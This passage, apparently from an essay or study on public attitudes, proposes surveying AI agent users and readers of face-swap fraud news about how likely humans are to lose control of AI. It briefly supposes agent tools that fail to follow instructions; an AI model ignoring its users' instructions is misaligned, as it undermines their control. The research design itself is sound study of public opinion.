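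Readers might become more worried about catastrophe even if media coverage doesn't change. To test this, researchers could survey people who use AI agents and people who have only read about face-swap fraud, before and after a widely reported accident, and ask how likely they think it is that humans will lose control of AI. If only the agent users became more worried about catastrophe, this would suggest that direct experience of a tool that doesn't follow instructions had raised a concern that years of police notices had not. If the agent users became more worried only about their bank accounts, their concern would still be limited to consumer protection.
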